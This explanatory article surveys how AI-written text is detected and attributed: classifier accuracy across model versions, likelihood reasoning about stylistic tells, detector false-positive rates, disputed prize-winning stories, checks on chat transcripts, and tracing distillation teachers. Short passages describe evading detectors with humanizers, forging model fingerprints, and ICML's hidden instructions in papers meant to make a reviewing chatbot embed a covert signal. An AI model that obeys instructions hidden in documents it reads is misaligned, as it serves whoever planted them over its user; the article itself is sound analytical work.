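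Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Marker words spiked around 2024 and then faded, but words had started getting longer and prose denser before chatbots were available. Long words in a recent paper are therefore poor evidence that a model helped write it.

### Testing old classifiers on new models

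Ko and colleagues tested whether the less visible part of a fingerprint lasts longer. They collected texts from four successive versions in each of five model families. They trained classifiers on the oldest version in each family to identify a text's model family, but not its version, and tested them on the three later versions. For example, the training texts came from models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the test texts came from models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

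The researchers gave all the models the same prompts, built from details such as a news article's headline. The answers had to be 90 to 220 words of continuous prose, with no headings or lists, so formatting could hardly help the classifiers. The training set had about 30,000 texts per family and covered news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. To test the classifiers on new subjects, the researchers used patent abstracts and forum questions. They also changed the instructions for these, telling the model to write as a patent specialist or a forum member.

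The table shows accuracy in per cent for the fine-tuned classifier of Sun and colleagues and for Ko and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Same versions and subjects | New subjects | Later versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 99.6 | 95.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| Ko and colleagues | 99.7 | 98.0 | 84.3 | 74.3 |
| *Guessing* | *20.0* | *20.0* | *20.0* | *20.0* |

The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell by nearly 28 points on new model versions, but by less than five on new subjects. Modarres and colleagues had found much larger drops on some new tasks, but where accuracy fell most, the task gave the models most of their content, while in Sun and colleagues' tests the models could always invent their own.

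Changing a model's size seems to matter much less than releasing a new version. On a separate collection of news articles, Ko and colleagues trained their method on small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, among other models, then tested it on much larger versions from the same generation. It was still right 99.7 per cent of the time.

### How the likelihood-based method works

An ordinary classifier learns whatever best separates its training examples. If a few phrases distinguish GPT-5 from Claude Opus 4.6, it can rely heavily on those phrases and fail when a later version drops them. Ko and colleagues instead train a model to imitate each model family.

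They start with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. For each family, they use LoRA, the light form of fine-tuning that Modarres and colleagues also used, to make the model better at predicting the next token in that family's texts. This produces five imitators. To attribute a new text, they run it through all five and record the probability that each one gives to every token. The family whose imitator predicts the text best is the most likely source.

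The simplest way to compare the imitators would be to multiply together each one's probabilities for all the tokens, but a single unusual token could then decide the result. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the GPT imitator gives 99 of them a probability 1.05 times as high as the Claude imitator does. Together, those 99 tokens favour GPT by a factor of about 125. But if the Claude imitator gives the remaining token a probability 1,000 times as high as the GPT imitator does, the overall result favours Claude by a factor of about eight.

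Ko and colleagues limit how much any one token can count. In its basic form, a family's score for a token is

score = product, over all rival families, of min(p_family / p_rival, 1)

where p is the probability that an imitator gives to the token. The family with the highest probability scores 1, and the others score less. The method averages these scores over the whole text. (The full version also averages over four settings that soften the ratios to different degrees.) In the example with two families, GPT scores 1 on 99 tokens and 0.001 on the other, for an average of 0.990. Claude scores about 0.952 on 99 tokens and 1 on the other, for an average of 0.953. GPT now wins, because many small advantages outweigh one large one.

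Conspicuous habits can change between versions. If a later GPT model starts using a phrase that was once common only in Claude's output, that phrase alone can't show which model wrote a text.

With 10,000 training texts per family, Sun and colleagues' method reached 66.0 per cent on later versions. The imitators reached 78.2 per cent without the limit on single tokens and 82.8 per cent with it, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from imitating the families and the rest from the limit. The limit made almost no difference when the versions stayed the same. With only 1,000 texts per family, the imitation method reached 80.1 per cent on later versions, more than any competing method reached with the full 30,000.

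### Where the errors went

Most of the errors were Gemini and GPT texts that Ko and colleagues' method attributed to Claude. On later versions, it misattributed 32.5 per cent of Gemini's texts and 13.7 per cent of GPT's in this way. When the subjects were new as well, these figures rose to 52.5 and 24.2 per cent. The method recognised more than 92 per cent of Claude's own texts.

The high figure for Claude overstates how reliable the label is. The test had equal numbers of texts from each family. Even if the method had recognised every Claude text, at most 68 per cent of the texts it labelled "Claude" would have come from Claude when the test used later versions, and at most 57 per cent when the subjects were also new.

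The age of the training models may explain this. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026 and was the newest of the five, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 dated from 2025. The method may have learned some features of recent models in general as features of Claude. Training on versions released at about the same time would test this. Accuracy also tended to fall as the test versions moved further from the training version, so a single average for "later versions" overstates accuracy on the newest ones.

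Newer models may be harder to tell apart in some tasks, even when the classifier has trained on them. Geng and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish abstracts rewritten by GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude models. With older versions, accuracy ranged from 76.9 to 95.3 per cent across six pairwise comparisons and one among all four models. With the newest versions, it ranged from 63.0 to 90.4 per cent. The newer models also kept more of the original wording, so classifiers had fewer of the models' own word choices to use.

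### Why part of the family pattern persists

Graphite's counts and Ko and colleagues' accuracy figures measure different things. A tell can disappear from Graphite's list when its frequency crosses a threshold, but a classifier can still use it if the model still overuses it slightly. The classifier can also use the many smaller differences that Graphite doesn't count, so it is less affected when a model drops a famous habit such as the em dash.

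Even so, the average of 84.3 per cent is well below 99.7, and results varied widely between families. Claude kept enough of its markers for nearly all of its later texts to be recognised, while Gemini lost much of what had identified it. Neither set of results shows whether the lasting features came from pretraining, from SFT data the developer reused, or from similar rewards.

The features that mark a text as machine-written seem to last longer than those that identify its model family. When Ko and colleagues added human texts to the training data, their method could still distinguish human from machine-written texts on later model versions and new subjects. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the human texts, it caught 97.25 per cent of the machine-written ones. Detectors that hadn't been trained on this collection did much worse. So a classifier that mistakes new Gemini texts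 for Claude's may still be right that a machine wrote them.

### Dating a text and naming the exact version

A model can't have written a text before it existed, so a correct attribution to GPT-6 Astra would rule out a date in 2025. A marker such as "need not" isn't enough to make that attribution, because people and older models use the phrase too. Style is even less useful for setting a latest date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available through the API, so a text with GPT-4o's habits could be newer than one with GPT-5's.

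Identifying which version wrote a text requires markers whose frequency changed between that version and its neighbours. It helps to have some that became more common and others that became rarer. For example, Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 used "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5. Many uses of one phrase and none of the other are evidence for the version that uses that phrase more, but a short text may contain neither. The comparison also assumes that one of these two models wrote the text.

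Ko and colleagues' method doesn't solve this problem, since it treats all versions of a family as one source. An investigator would need samples from each candidate version, preferably generated from the same prompt with the same settings. If a model changes without getting a new name, the investigator also needs to know when each sample was generated. Once a developer has completely withdrawn a version, nobody outside the company can produce new samples, so any comparison depends on texts that someone saved before then.

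## Judging whether a text or a chat transcript is what it claims to be

Someone may pass off text written by a model, such as a product review, survey answer, quotation or short story, as a person's work, or may invent or alter a conversation and attribute it to a chatbot. The same tics can appear in both cases, but they aren't equally useful as evidence, because a person who submits a machine-written story usually hopes nobody will notice them, while a person who forges a transcript may add them on purpose.

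### How far one marker should raise a suspicion

The weight of a marker depends on its likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds before seeing the marker by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(marker, if a model wrote it) / P(marker, if a person wrote it)

Suppose a phrase appears in 8 per cent of a model's texts and 0.4 per cent of comparable texts by people. Finding the phrase in a text then multiplies the odds that the model wrote it by 20. If an editor initially thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the model wrote the text, the odds rise from 2 to 98 to 40 to 98, a probability of about 29 per cent. If the editor started at 50 per cent, the probability rises to about 95 per cent.

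The first editor should still hesitate. If the model wrote 200 of 10,000 submissions, the phrase appears in 16 of those 200 and in about 39 of the 9,800 that people wrote. People therefore wrote most of the submissions that contain the phrase, even though the model uses it far more often.

Suppose a new version of the model uses the phrase in only 0.8 per cent of its texts. The ratio falls to 2, and finding the phrase raises the editor's suspicion from 2 per cent to only about 4 per cent. Changes like this are common between versions, and the editor may not know which version a writer would have used, or that the model has changed.

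Several markers are stronger evidence than one, but multiplying their ratios can exaggerate the evidence. If a second phrase also has a ratio of 20, multiplying the two gives 400, which would raise a 2 per cent suspicion to 89 per cent. That is correct only if the phrases occur independently, and people who like one formal phrase tend to like others. If 60 per cent of the model's texts with the first phrase also contain the second, compared with 30 per cent of the human texts with the first, the second phrase multiplies the ratio by only 2. The combined ratio is then 40, and the probability is about 45 per cent.

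### The human rate depends on the genre

The comparison must also use the right kind of human writing. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted "not X, but Y" and closely related constructions in texts by people and by Claude models of three sizes. The prompts asked for a particular genre and didn't mention these constructions. The table shows the counts per 10,000 words.

| Genre | People | Claude models |
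|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |

People used the construction about 14 times as often in argumentative essays as in encyclopedia articles. Someone who judged essays by the encyclopedia rate would therefore suspect many human essayists. In informal answers, the construction would even be evidence of a human writer.

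These rates can give a rough likelihood ratio for a whole text. If occurrences are random, finding k of them in n thousand words gives

ratio = (m / h)^k × e^(−(m − h) × n)

where m and h are the model's and people's rates per thousand words. Three occurrences in a 1,000-word speech give a ratio of only about 1.8. One in a 1,000-word informal answer gives about 0.3, so it is roughly three times as probable from a person. Boggia suggests that three or more in a short passage strongly indicate machine writing. In a 300-word extract from a speech, the ratio would be about 6.5, and less if human speakers tend to use the construction in clusters.

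The rates are uncertain. Boggia had fewer than 20 short speech extracts each from models and humans, and the human ones came from speakers such as Jefferson and Lincoln. Only the differences for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant, and Boggia notes that neither would remain so after correcting for testing seven genres. The counting program may also have overcounted the construction in human writing. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82 per cent of its matches in model text were correct, compared with only 17 per cent in human text. If the English version has the same weakness, people use the construction less than the table suggests.

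The model also matters. *AI Tells*, the Graphite study, found a much larger gap in web articles. It reported that GPT-6 Astra used a broader group of corrective phrases, including "rather than", about 12 times as often as people did (cited in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, 2026).

Reading the construction in context can help more than counting how often it appears. Peng and colleagues distinguish corrections of something a reader might believe from corrections that nobody needed and those that deny something true. In Mandarin, the commercial chatbots used the construction without a good reason more often than people did. A reader can make this judgement about a single text, although readers may disagree.

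### How well people recognise machine writing

Practice with chatbots seems to matter a great deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge whether a human or a model had written non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote each of the others using the title and subtitle of one of the human articles.

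Four of the judges rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing. They flagged 57 per cent of the machine-written articles and about 52 per cent of the human ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag was therefore about 1.1, which means it was almost no evidence that a machine had written the article. These judges still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. They often took unusual words or a neutral tone as signs of a machine.

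The other five often used chatbots for writing or editing. On the same articles, they flagged 93 per cent of the machine-written ones and 3 per cent of the human ones, a ratio of about 28. They then judged four more batches, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles in total, a machine-written one that it missed. It wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles. This is an excellent result, but a panel that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of human articles would still make no errors on 150 of them about one time in twenty.

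The individual experts were less dependable than the panel. One caught only five of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote when told to sound human. Another, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on a list of typical AI words, wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the batch that included Claude's. The panel did well because its members usually made different mistakes, so a single reader, even a confident one, shouldn't be assumed to be as accurate.

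All the judges were native English speakers reading American non-fiction, and the models date from 2024. The results don't establish whether the same people could judge a short story from another country or the prose of a 2026 model.

### How often detectors are wrong

The best commercial detectors now rarely misclassify ordinary human prose as AI-written. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages of about 500 words by well-known writers, all from before ChatGPT. It also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages, first in imitation of an author whose work they had seen and then from a simple prompt on the same topic. The table shows the error rates in per cent.

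| Detector | Human passages flagged | Simple AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Originality.ai | 4 | 0 | 18 | 29 |

A model given five samples of an author's work got past the detector Pangram in a quarter of the scientific cases. A "human" result is therefore weaker evidence than an "AI" result, especially when the writer had a reason to avoid detection.

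Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages as AI-written. Of these, 16 were fiction, about one in ten of the human fiction passages tested. This is surprising because an earlier test by the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, found that it reliably recognised human texts, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. The results may differ because the tests used different versions of the detector or different authors. A detector's average error rate across all genres can hide a high error rate in the genre of the disputed text.

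A detector that wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of human passages would still make no errors in 495 about one time in twenty, if the passages were independent. They may not be, since Epoch AI used five from each author. At that error rate, a detector that catches nearly all machine text would flag it about 165 times as often as human text, and a flag would raise a 2 per cent suspicion to 77 per cent. A larger test suggests that Pangram does better. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period and caught about 71 per cent of machine-written texts in a non-English test. Those two rates would give a ratio of about 7,000.

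Some detectors wrongly flag human text far more often than others. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, including consumer and restaurant reviews. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the study, the open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78 per cent of human text, while the three commercial ones stayed below 1 per cent. A report that a detector flagged a text therefore means little unless it gives the detector's name and version.

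The rate of false accusations also depends on which labels are counted as accusations. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. False accusations were rare when only the "AI" label counted, but for GPTZero they became about ten times as common when "mixed" and low-confidence results counted as well.

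Running a second detector adds less evidence than it might seem to. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.7 between the scores of Pangram and GPTZero. Some of this agreement is to be expected if both are usually right. But both also gave higher scores to texts with many long or academic words, so both could wrongly flag a writer who favours such words.

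The same problem arises within one document. A conference track rejected 178 papers in 2026 after Pangram flagged a large share of the sections in each. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, observe that independent errors in so many sections would be improbable. But an author's style runs through the whole paper and could cause the same error many times, and nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

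### Polished text and invented content

People very often write something themselves and then ask a chatbot to improve it, so the resulting text is partly human and partly machine-written. A restaurant review polished this way may still describe a real meal, but it may read just like one that was wholly invented.

Saha and colleagues tested this with 3,499 academic peer reviews that people wrote in 2017 or earlier. They had models polish these reviews and write new ones from scratch. Pangram labelled 98.3 per cent of the new reviews "AI", 3.1 per cent of the polished ones and none of the originals. GPTZero's figures were 95.8, 3.4 and 1 per cent.

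Even an error rate of 3 per cent can harm many people. A hypothetical conference with 75,000 reviews, about as many as a large one now receives, allows polishing but forbids machine-written reviews. Models wrote 5,000 of the reviews and polished 40,000. At Pangram's rates, the conference would catch about 4,915 offenders and accuse 1,240 reviewers who had followed the rules, so one accusation in five would be wrong.

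Karr and colleagues found far higher rates when they had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 abstracts of academic papers. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the unaltered abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the structure and meaning, and dropped any polished review that had grown by more than a quarter. Karr and colleagues asked for better prose that sounded more human, with at least some changes. "Polishing" can evidently mean anything from fixing the grammar to replacing most of the wording. Saha and colleagues also counted only the label "AI", while Karr and colleagues counted every score of 0.5 or more.

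How strongly a flag supports one of these explanations depends on which other one it is compared with. In the test by Saha and colleagues, Pangram's "AI" label was about 32 times as common for fully machine-written reviews as for polished ones. In the other test, Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the recent abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article alone and 80 per cent of the rewritten ones, a ratio of about 1.2. A flag in that test was good evidence that a model had changed or produced the wording, but it gave almost no indication of who had originally written the abstract.

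Karr and colleagues also found that the detectors flagged many recent abstracts in their published form. Pangram flagged 27 per cent of those in theology and 2 per cent of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues warn that detectors may treat some fields unfairly. But the detectors flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which suggests that the field's usual style did not cause the flags. Recent theologians may be using chatbots more, which a journal might well allow.

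Saha and colleagues found that models asked to polish a review sometimes added new points when the reviewer also uploaded the paper or didn't ask the model to preserve the content. Detectors labelled these reviews "AI" more often. Comparing the polished review with the reviewer's draft would show what the model had added.

People who set out to deceive may face less risk of detection than those who polish openly. They can use a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection, while an honest writer has no reason to. How well such programs work varies a lot. After Karr and colleagues ran the machine-written and rewritten abstracts through a commercial humanizer, the detectors caught fewer than 4 per cent. When Saha and colleagues used a different method on machine-written reviews, Pangram still labelled 93 per cent of them "AI" or "mixed".

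Some texts, such as a 20-word quotation, are too short for a fingerprint. A journalist can check the quotation better by asking the speaker or finding the recording. A survey answer may be just as short. A survey company can compare many answers from one account, but it then learns about the account rather than any single answer.

### Two prize-winning stories

In May 2026, the literary magazine Granta published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Scroll.in reported that the writer and researcher Nabeel Qureshi pointed to passages in the story that seemed typical of ChatGPT. Other readers soon joined in. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* describes the complaint as based on "syntactical tics" and a detector's verdict.

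*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that the detector, Pangram, checked every winning story since 2012 and flagged Nazir's and two others as involving at least "some" use of AI. Scroll.in reports that a Pangram scientist said no winning story from before 2025 appeared to be machine-written.

Kejera objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write "non-standard" English. The older stories help test this objection because they too came from Africa, the Caribbean, Asia and the Pacific. With five winners a year, there would be about 65 of them, and Pangram apparently flagged none of them as AI-written. A large bias against such writing is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. A detector that wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of such stories would still flag none of the 65 about one time in twenty.

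The detector's result also overlaps with the readers' complaint, because a program trained on machine-written text probably responds to some of the same sentence patterns the readers noticed. Anyone who treats the two as separate confirmations counts some of the evidence twice.

Granta then asked Claude about the story. Claude answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Such an answer sounds more precise than it is. When Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether articles were machine-written, without further guidance, it flagged 71 per cent of the machine-written ones and 7 per cent of the human ones, a ratio of about 11. Granta would have needed similar figures for Claude and literary fiction to know how much weight to give Claude's answer. Sigrid Rausing of Granta conceded that "perhaps we never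 will know".

Nazir insisted that the story was his own work. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated for a month without using detectors. Farook explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the Foundation was concerned about artistic ownership and consent, and considered detectors inconclusive on their own. It interviewed all the regional winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It concluded that none of them had used AI to write their stories. On June 30, it named Nazir the overall winner (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026).

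Drafts are better evidence than style because they bear directly on how the story was written. A writer who works through several versions normally leaves traces of them, while someone who pastes in a finished story has to fake them afterwards. A chatbot could help with that, but faking weeks of consistent files and then discussing them in an interview is much harder than deleting a few tics. The Foundation described the kinds of evidence it saw but gave no details, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement. Its decision settled who won but didn't restore the prize's partnership with Granta, which Granta had ended during the dispute, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

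A similar dispute followed in the autumn, when The Atlantic published allegations about "The Blue Fighter", the story for which the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. In November, the prize's organisers confirmed the award after their own review. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) reports that they found "no evidence" of generative AI use. That finding is much stronger evidence if the reviewers examined material likely to reveal AI use. Bartlett (2026), in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, reports that the case has raised questions about racial bias and the reliability of detectors.

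Other cases end without anyone establishing who wrote the text. The University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* reports that Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 under similar suspicion. A withdrawal reflects how much risk a publisher will accept, and it would make sense even if the publisher were still quite unsure who wrote the book.

### Transcripts that people attribute to a chatbot

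Someone who fakes a chat transcript, unlike an ordinary writer, is trying to make the text look like a particular chatbot's and has probably heard of that chatbot's best-known habits.

Forgers who imitate a chatbot can reverse what a marker indicates. If a chatbot opens 30 per cent of its answers with a famous phrase that people almost never use, the phrase is strong evidence against a student who claims to have written the text. But if forgers use it in 60 per cent of their fakes, the ratio in favour of a genuine transcript is 0.5, and the phrase counts slightly against it. A habit that few people know about is more useful. If it appears in 30 per cent of genuine answers and 3 per cent of fakes, the ratio is 10, though it could fall once the habit is published and forgers can copy it.

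Imitators may also copy habits that the model has dropped, such as Claude's em dashes. A screenshot full of em dashes is suspicious if someone attributes it to Opus 5.5, although the user could have asked for dashes or pasted in text that the model imitated.

A match in style supports a transcript much less than a mismatch counts against it. A forger could have the chatbot itself write the text, for example by asking it for a speech by a menacing robot in a play, and then publish the speech without the request. The speech would carry the model's real fingerprint, but the transcript would still be misleading. Changing one sentence in a long, genuine answer would also leave the fingerprint almost intact, even if that was the only sentence readers cared about.

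Classifiers have the same weakness. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that people can rewrite a text so that classifiers attribute it to another model of their choice.

### Logs, shared links and repeat runs

The best evidence for a disputed conversation is usually the record on the company's servers, if it still exists. A complete log contains the user's messages, the exact answers, the time, the model version and any hidden instructions. Comparing the transcript with this log can reveal a missing request or an altered sentence, which analyzing the style can't. But outsiders rarely have access to such logs, and the company may have an interest in the outcome. Privacy rules may also prevent the company from publishing a user's conversation, or may have led it to delete the record.

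Some chatbots let users share a conversation through a link to a page on the company's website. Such a link is much better evidence than a screenshot, since anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it. A reader should check that the link leads to the company's real address and that the page shows the conversation from the beginning. Even then, the page may leave out custom instructions or facts the chatbot had stored from earlier conversations, either of which could have prompted a strange answer.

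An investigator who has the full prompt can also run it again and check whether the same kind of answer comes back. An identical answer is unlikely even if the transcript is genuine, because most chatbots choose their words with some randomness. If a similar answer appears in three runs out of a hundred, the transcript is at least plausible, though a forger could have picked a plausible answer.

Failure to reproduce an answer is weak evidence against a transcript unless there are many runs. If a chatbot gives a shocking reply once in 200 attempts on average, a hundred runs would miss it about 61 per cent of the time, and a thousand would miss it less than 1 per cent. People are more likely to post the one shocking reply than the 199 dull ones, so published transcripts will tend to be hard to reproduce. The runs must also use the same version and settings as the original chat. If the company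 has since changed the model or its system prompt, even a thousand failures may mean only that the new version behaves differently.

Openly available models allow a stricter test, because the investigator can keep an exact copy. If the person who posted the transcript set the model to always pick the most probable token, rerunning the same prompt with the same software should give the same answer almost word for word. If the model sampled tokens at random, the investigator can still calculate the probability it assigns to each token of the disputed answer. Somebody may have added a sentence full of very improbable tokens, although genuine answers contain some improbable tokens too.

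Organisers who expect a dispute can plant a marker in advance. Saha and colleagues describe how the machine learning conference ICML did this in 2026 by hiding instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, so that a chatbot given the file would include a covert signal in its review. Because the organisers chose the signal, they could calculate how often it would appear by chance. Investigators of an ordinary tic have to estimate the equivalent rate from other people's writing. The method works only if the reviewer gives the chatbot the file and doesn't notice the instructions or remove the signal.

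## Inferring which model another model was trained on

Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually forbid customers to train competing models on its answers. A company that suspects a rival of doing so can rarely inspect the rival's training data, but it can collect answers from the rival's model and check which model's style they resemble. The model that supplied the answers for training is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. In small experiments where the teacher was already known, researchers have correctly identified it from style. Style is much weaker evidence in a dispute between companies, because two models can write alike even if neither learned from the other.

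### How a student picks up its teacher's style

Sun and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning passes on a teacher's style. They fine-tuned the base versions of two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues written by ChatGPT. This cut the accuracy of telling the two models apart from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

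Sun and colleagues also reversed the experiment, using one base model and two teachers. They had the post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma each answer the UltraChat prompts, then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning alone doesn't produce such a large difference, since Suzuki and colleagues could barely tell apart copies of a model that they had fine-tuned on the same examples.

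In these small models, the SFT examples seem to have influenced style more than the base model did. But the 98.9 per cent measures only how much the two students differ from each other. To show that each student learned to write like its own teacher, someone would have to train a classifier on the teachers' answers and test it on the students'. Sun and colleagues don't report that test, but Ko and colleagues ran one much like it.

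### Six students with stated teachers

Ko and colleagues collected six openly available models whose makers name the teacher model. Each student wrote 1,997 short texts, which the researchers compared with three candidate teacher families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. As in their work on new model versions, they trained an imitator of each family and checked which imitator best predicted each text. If a student wrote out its reasoning before answering, they scored only the answer.

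The imitators' raw scores aren't quite comparable, because one imitator may be better than another at predicting chatbot text in general. Ko and colleagues therefore adjusted each score:

adjusted score = ((s − s₀) − μ) / σ

Here s is the average log-probability that the imitator gives to the text's tokens, and s₀ is the same average for the underlying model before imitation training. The difference, s − s₀, measures how much the training raised this average. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that difference over texts by Llama and Mistral models, which are not among the candidates.

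Suppose the training improved the GPT imitator's prediction of a text by 0.30, and that imitator's mean improvement is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its adjusted score is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.05 = 2. If the Claude imitator improved by 0.35, but its mean is 0.30 with the same standard deviation, its adjusted score is only 1. The text then counts as GPT's, although the Claude imitator improved more.

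The table shows the percentage of each student's texts that the method attributed to each family.

| Student's base model | Stated teacher | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 | 87.3 | 11.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 92.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus | 23.0 | 76.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4 | 10.6 | 76.0 |
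| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 6.1 | 63.3 |

The most common attribution was correct for all six students. Random guessing among three families would do that about once in 729 attempts. But six is a small sample, and a method that identifies the right teacher only 61 per cent of the time would get all six right about one time in twenty.

Two of the students started from Qwen3-8B. The method assigned one to GPT and the other to Gemini, so the base model can't have determined the result, though it may have influenced it. The method attributed nearly a third of the Gemini student's texts to GPT, and Ko and colleagues don't report how it would have classified Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning on Gemini's answers.

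Identifying the teacher would be harder in a real dispute. Here the true teacher's family was always among the three candidates, and in at least four of the six cases the stated teacher was the exact version whose texts the imitators had learned from. A developer accused of distillation might have used several teachers, or an unfamiliar version of one, and then changed the student's style with its own preference tuning.

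### Telling students from their teachers

Modarres and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They trained classifiers to distinguish three student models from their teachers, a task on which guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 74.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and its 4-billion-parameter student, 77.9 per cent for Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B, and 99.6 per cent for Mistral NeMo 12B and its 8-billion-parameter student. The classifiers distinguished the Llama student from its teacher more easily than they distinguished the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 from each other.

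Both sets of results can be right, because a student model can resemble its teacher more than any other candidate and still differ from it measurably. Suppose a teacher uses a phrase ten times in 10,000 words, its student uses it seven times, and two other candidate teachers use it once and twice. The student's rate is closest to its teacher's, but given enough text, a classifier could still tell the two apart.

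The students also learned in different ways. The six students in Ko and colleagues' study were fine-tuned on answers that the teacher had written. Nvidia made the Llama and Mistral students, which it calls Minitron, by removing parts of a larger model and training what was left to match the larger model's probabilities for every possible next token in ordinary text. Google also trained Gemma 2 2B to match a larger model's probabilities, but it didn't identify that model as the 27-billion-parameter version.

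A student can learn a lot from such probabilities without processing any answers its teacher wrote. Post-training, which gives a chatbot much of its style, happens afterwards and may differ between student and teacher. The results of Modarres and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about whether a company's model would pick up a rival's style if the company fine-tuned it on the rival's answers.

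The near-perfect result for the Mistral pair may have little to do with style in the usual sense. A classifier that used only length, layout, punctuation and repetition was right 99.4 per cent of the time. Even after Modarres and colleagues removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, leaving it little besides length and repetition, it was right 98.4 per cent of the time. A full paraphrase of the original answers reduced its accuracy to 73.1 per cent. One model's answers may have been rambling or repetitive, which a paraphrase would tend to reduce. Differences in post-training can have an equally large effect. Sun and colleagues could tell the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its post-trained version 96.8 per cent of the time.

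### From overused phrases to a family tree

The best-known public attempt to trace models' ancestry from their style is based on "slop", the stock phrases that chatbots overuse. Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* explains how to build a "slop profile" for each model and arrange the models in a tree by how similar their profiles are. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on how the profiles work.

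Each model first writes stories from a set of prompts. A program counts single words, and also pairs and triples of neighbouring words after dropping very common ones, so "voice barely above a whisper" becomes "voice barely whisper". It then compares each count with human writing:

ratio = frequency in the model's stories / frequency in human writing

The human frequencies for single words come from a general word-frequency database, and those for phrases come from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books. In 2,000 stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human text, and the phrase "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common.

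A model's profile consists of the 120 words, 40 word pairs and 40 word triples it overuses most. Each must appear in responses to at least three prompts, which excludes a character's name that one story repeats fifty times.

Paech and colleagues then compared the order of the entries in each pair of profiles and grouped the models whose rankings differed least. The toolkit can also use PHYLIP, a program that biologists use to reconstruct evolutionary trees. The toolkit records only whether each word or phrase is in a model's profile, treating it like an inherited trait, and PHYLIP looks for the tree that requires the fewest changes.

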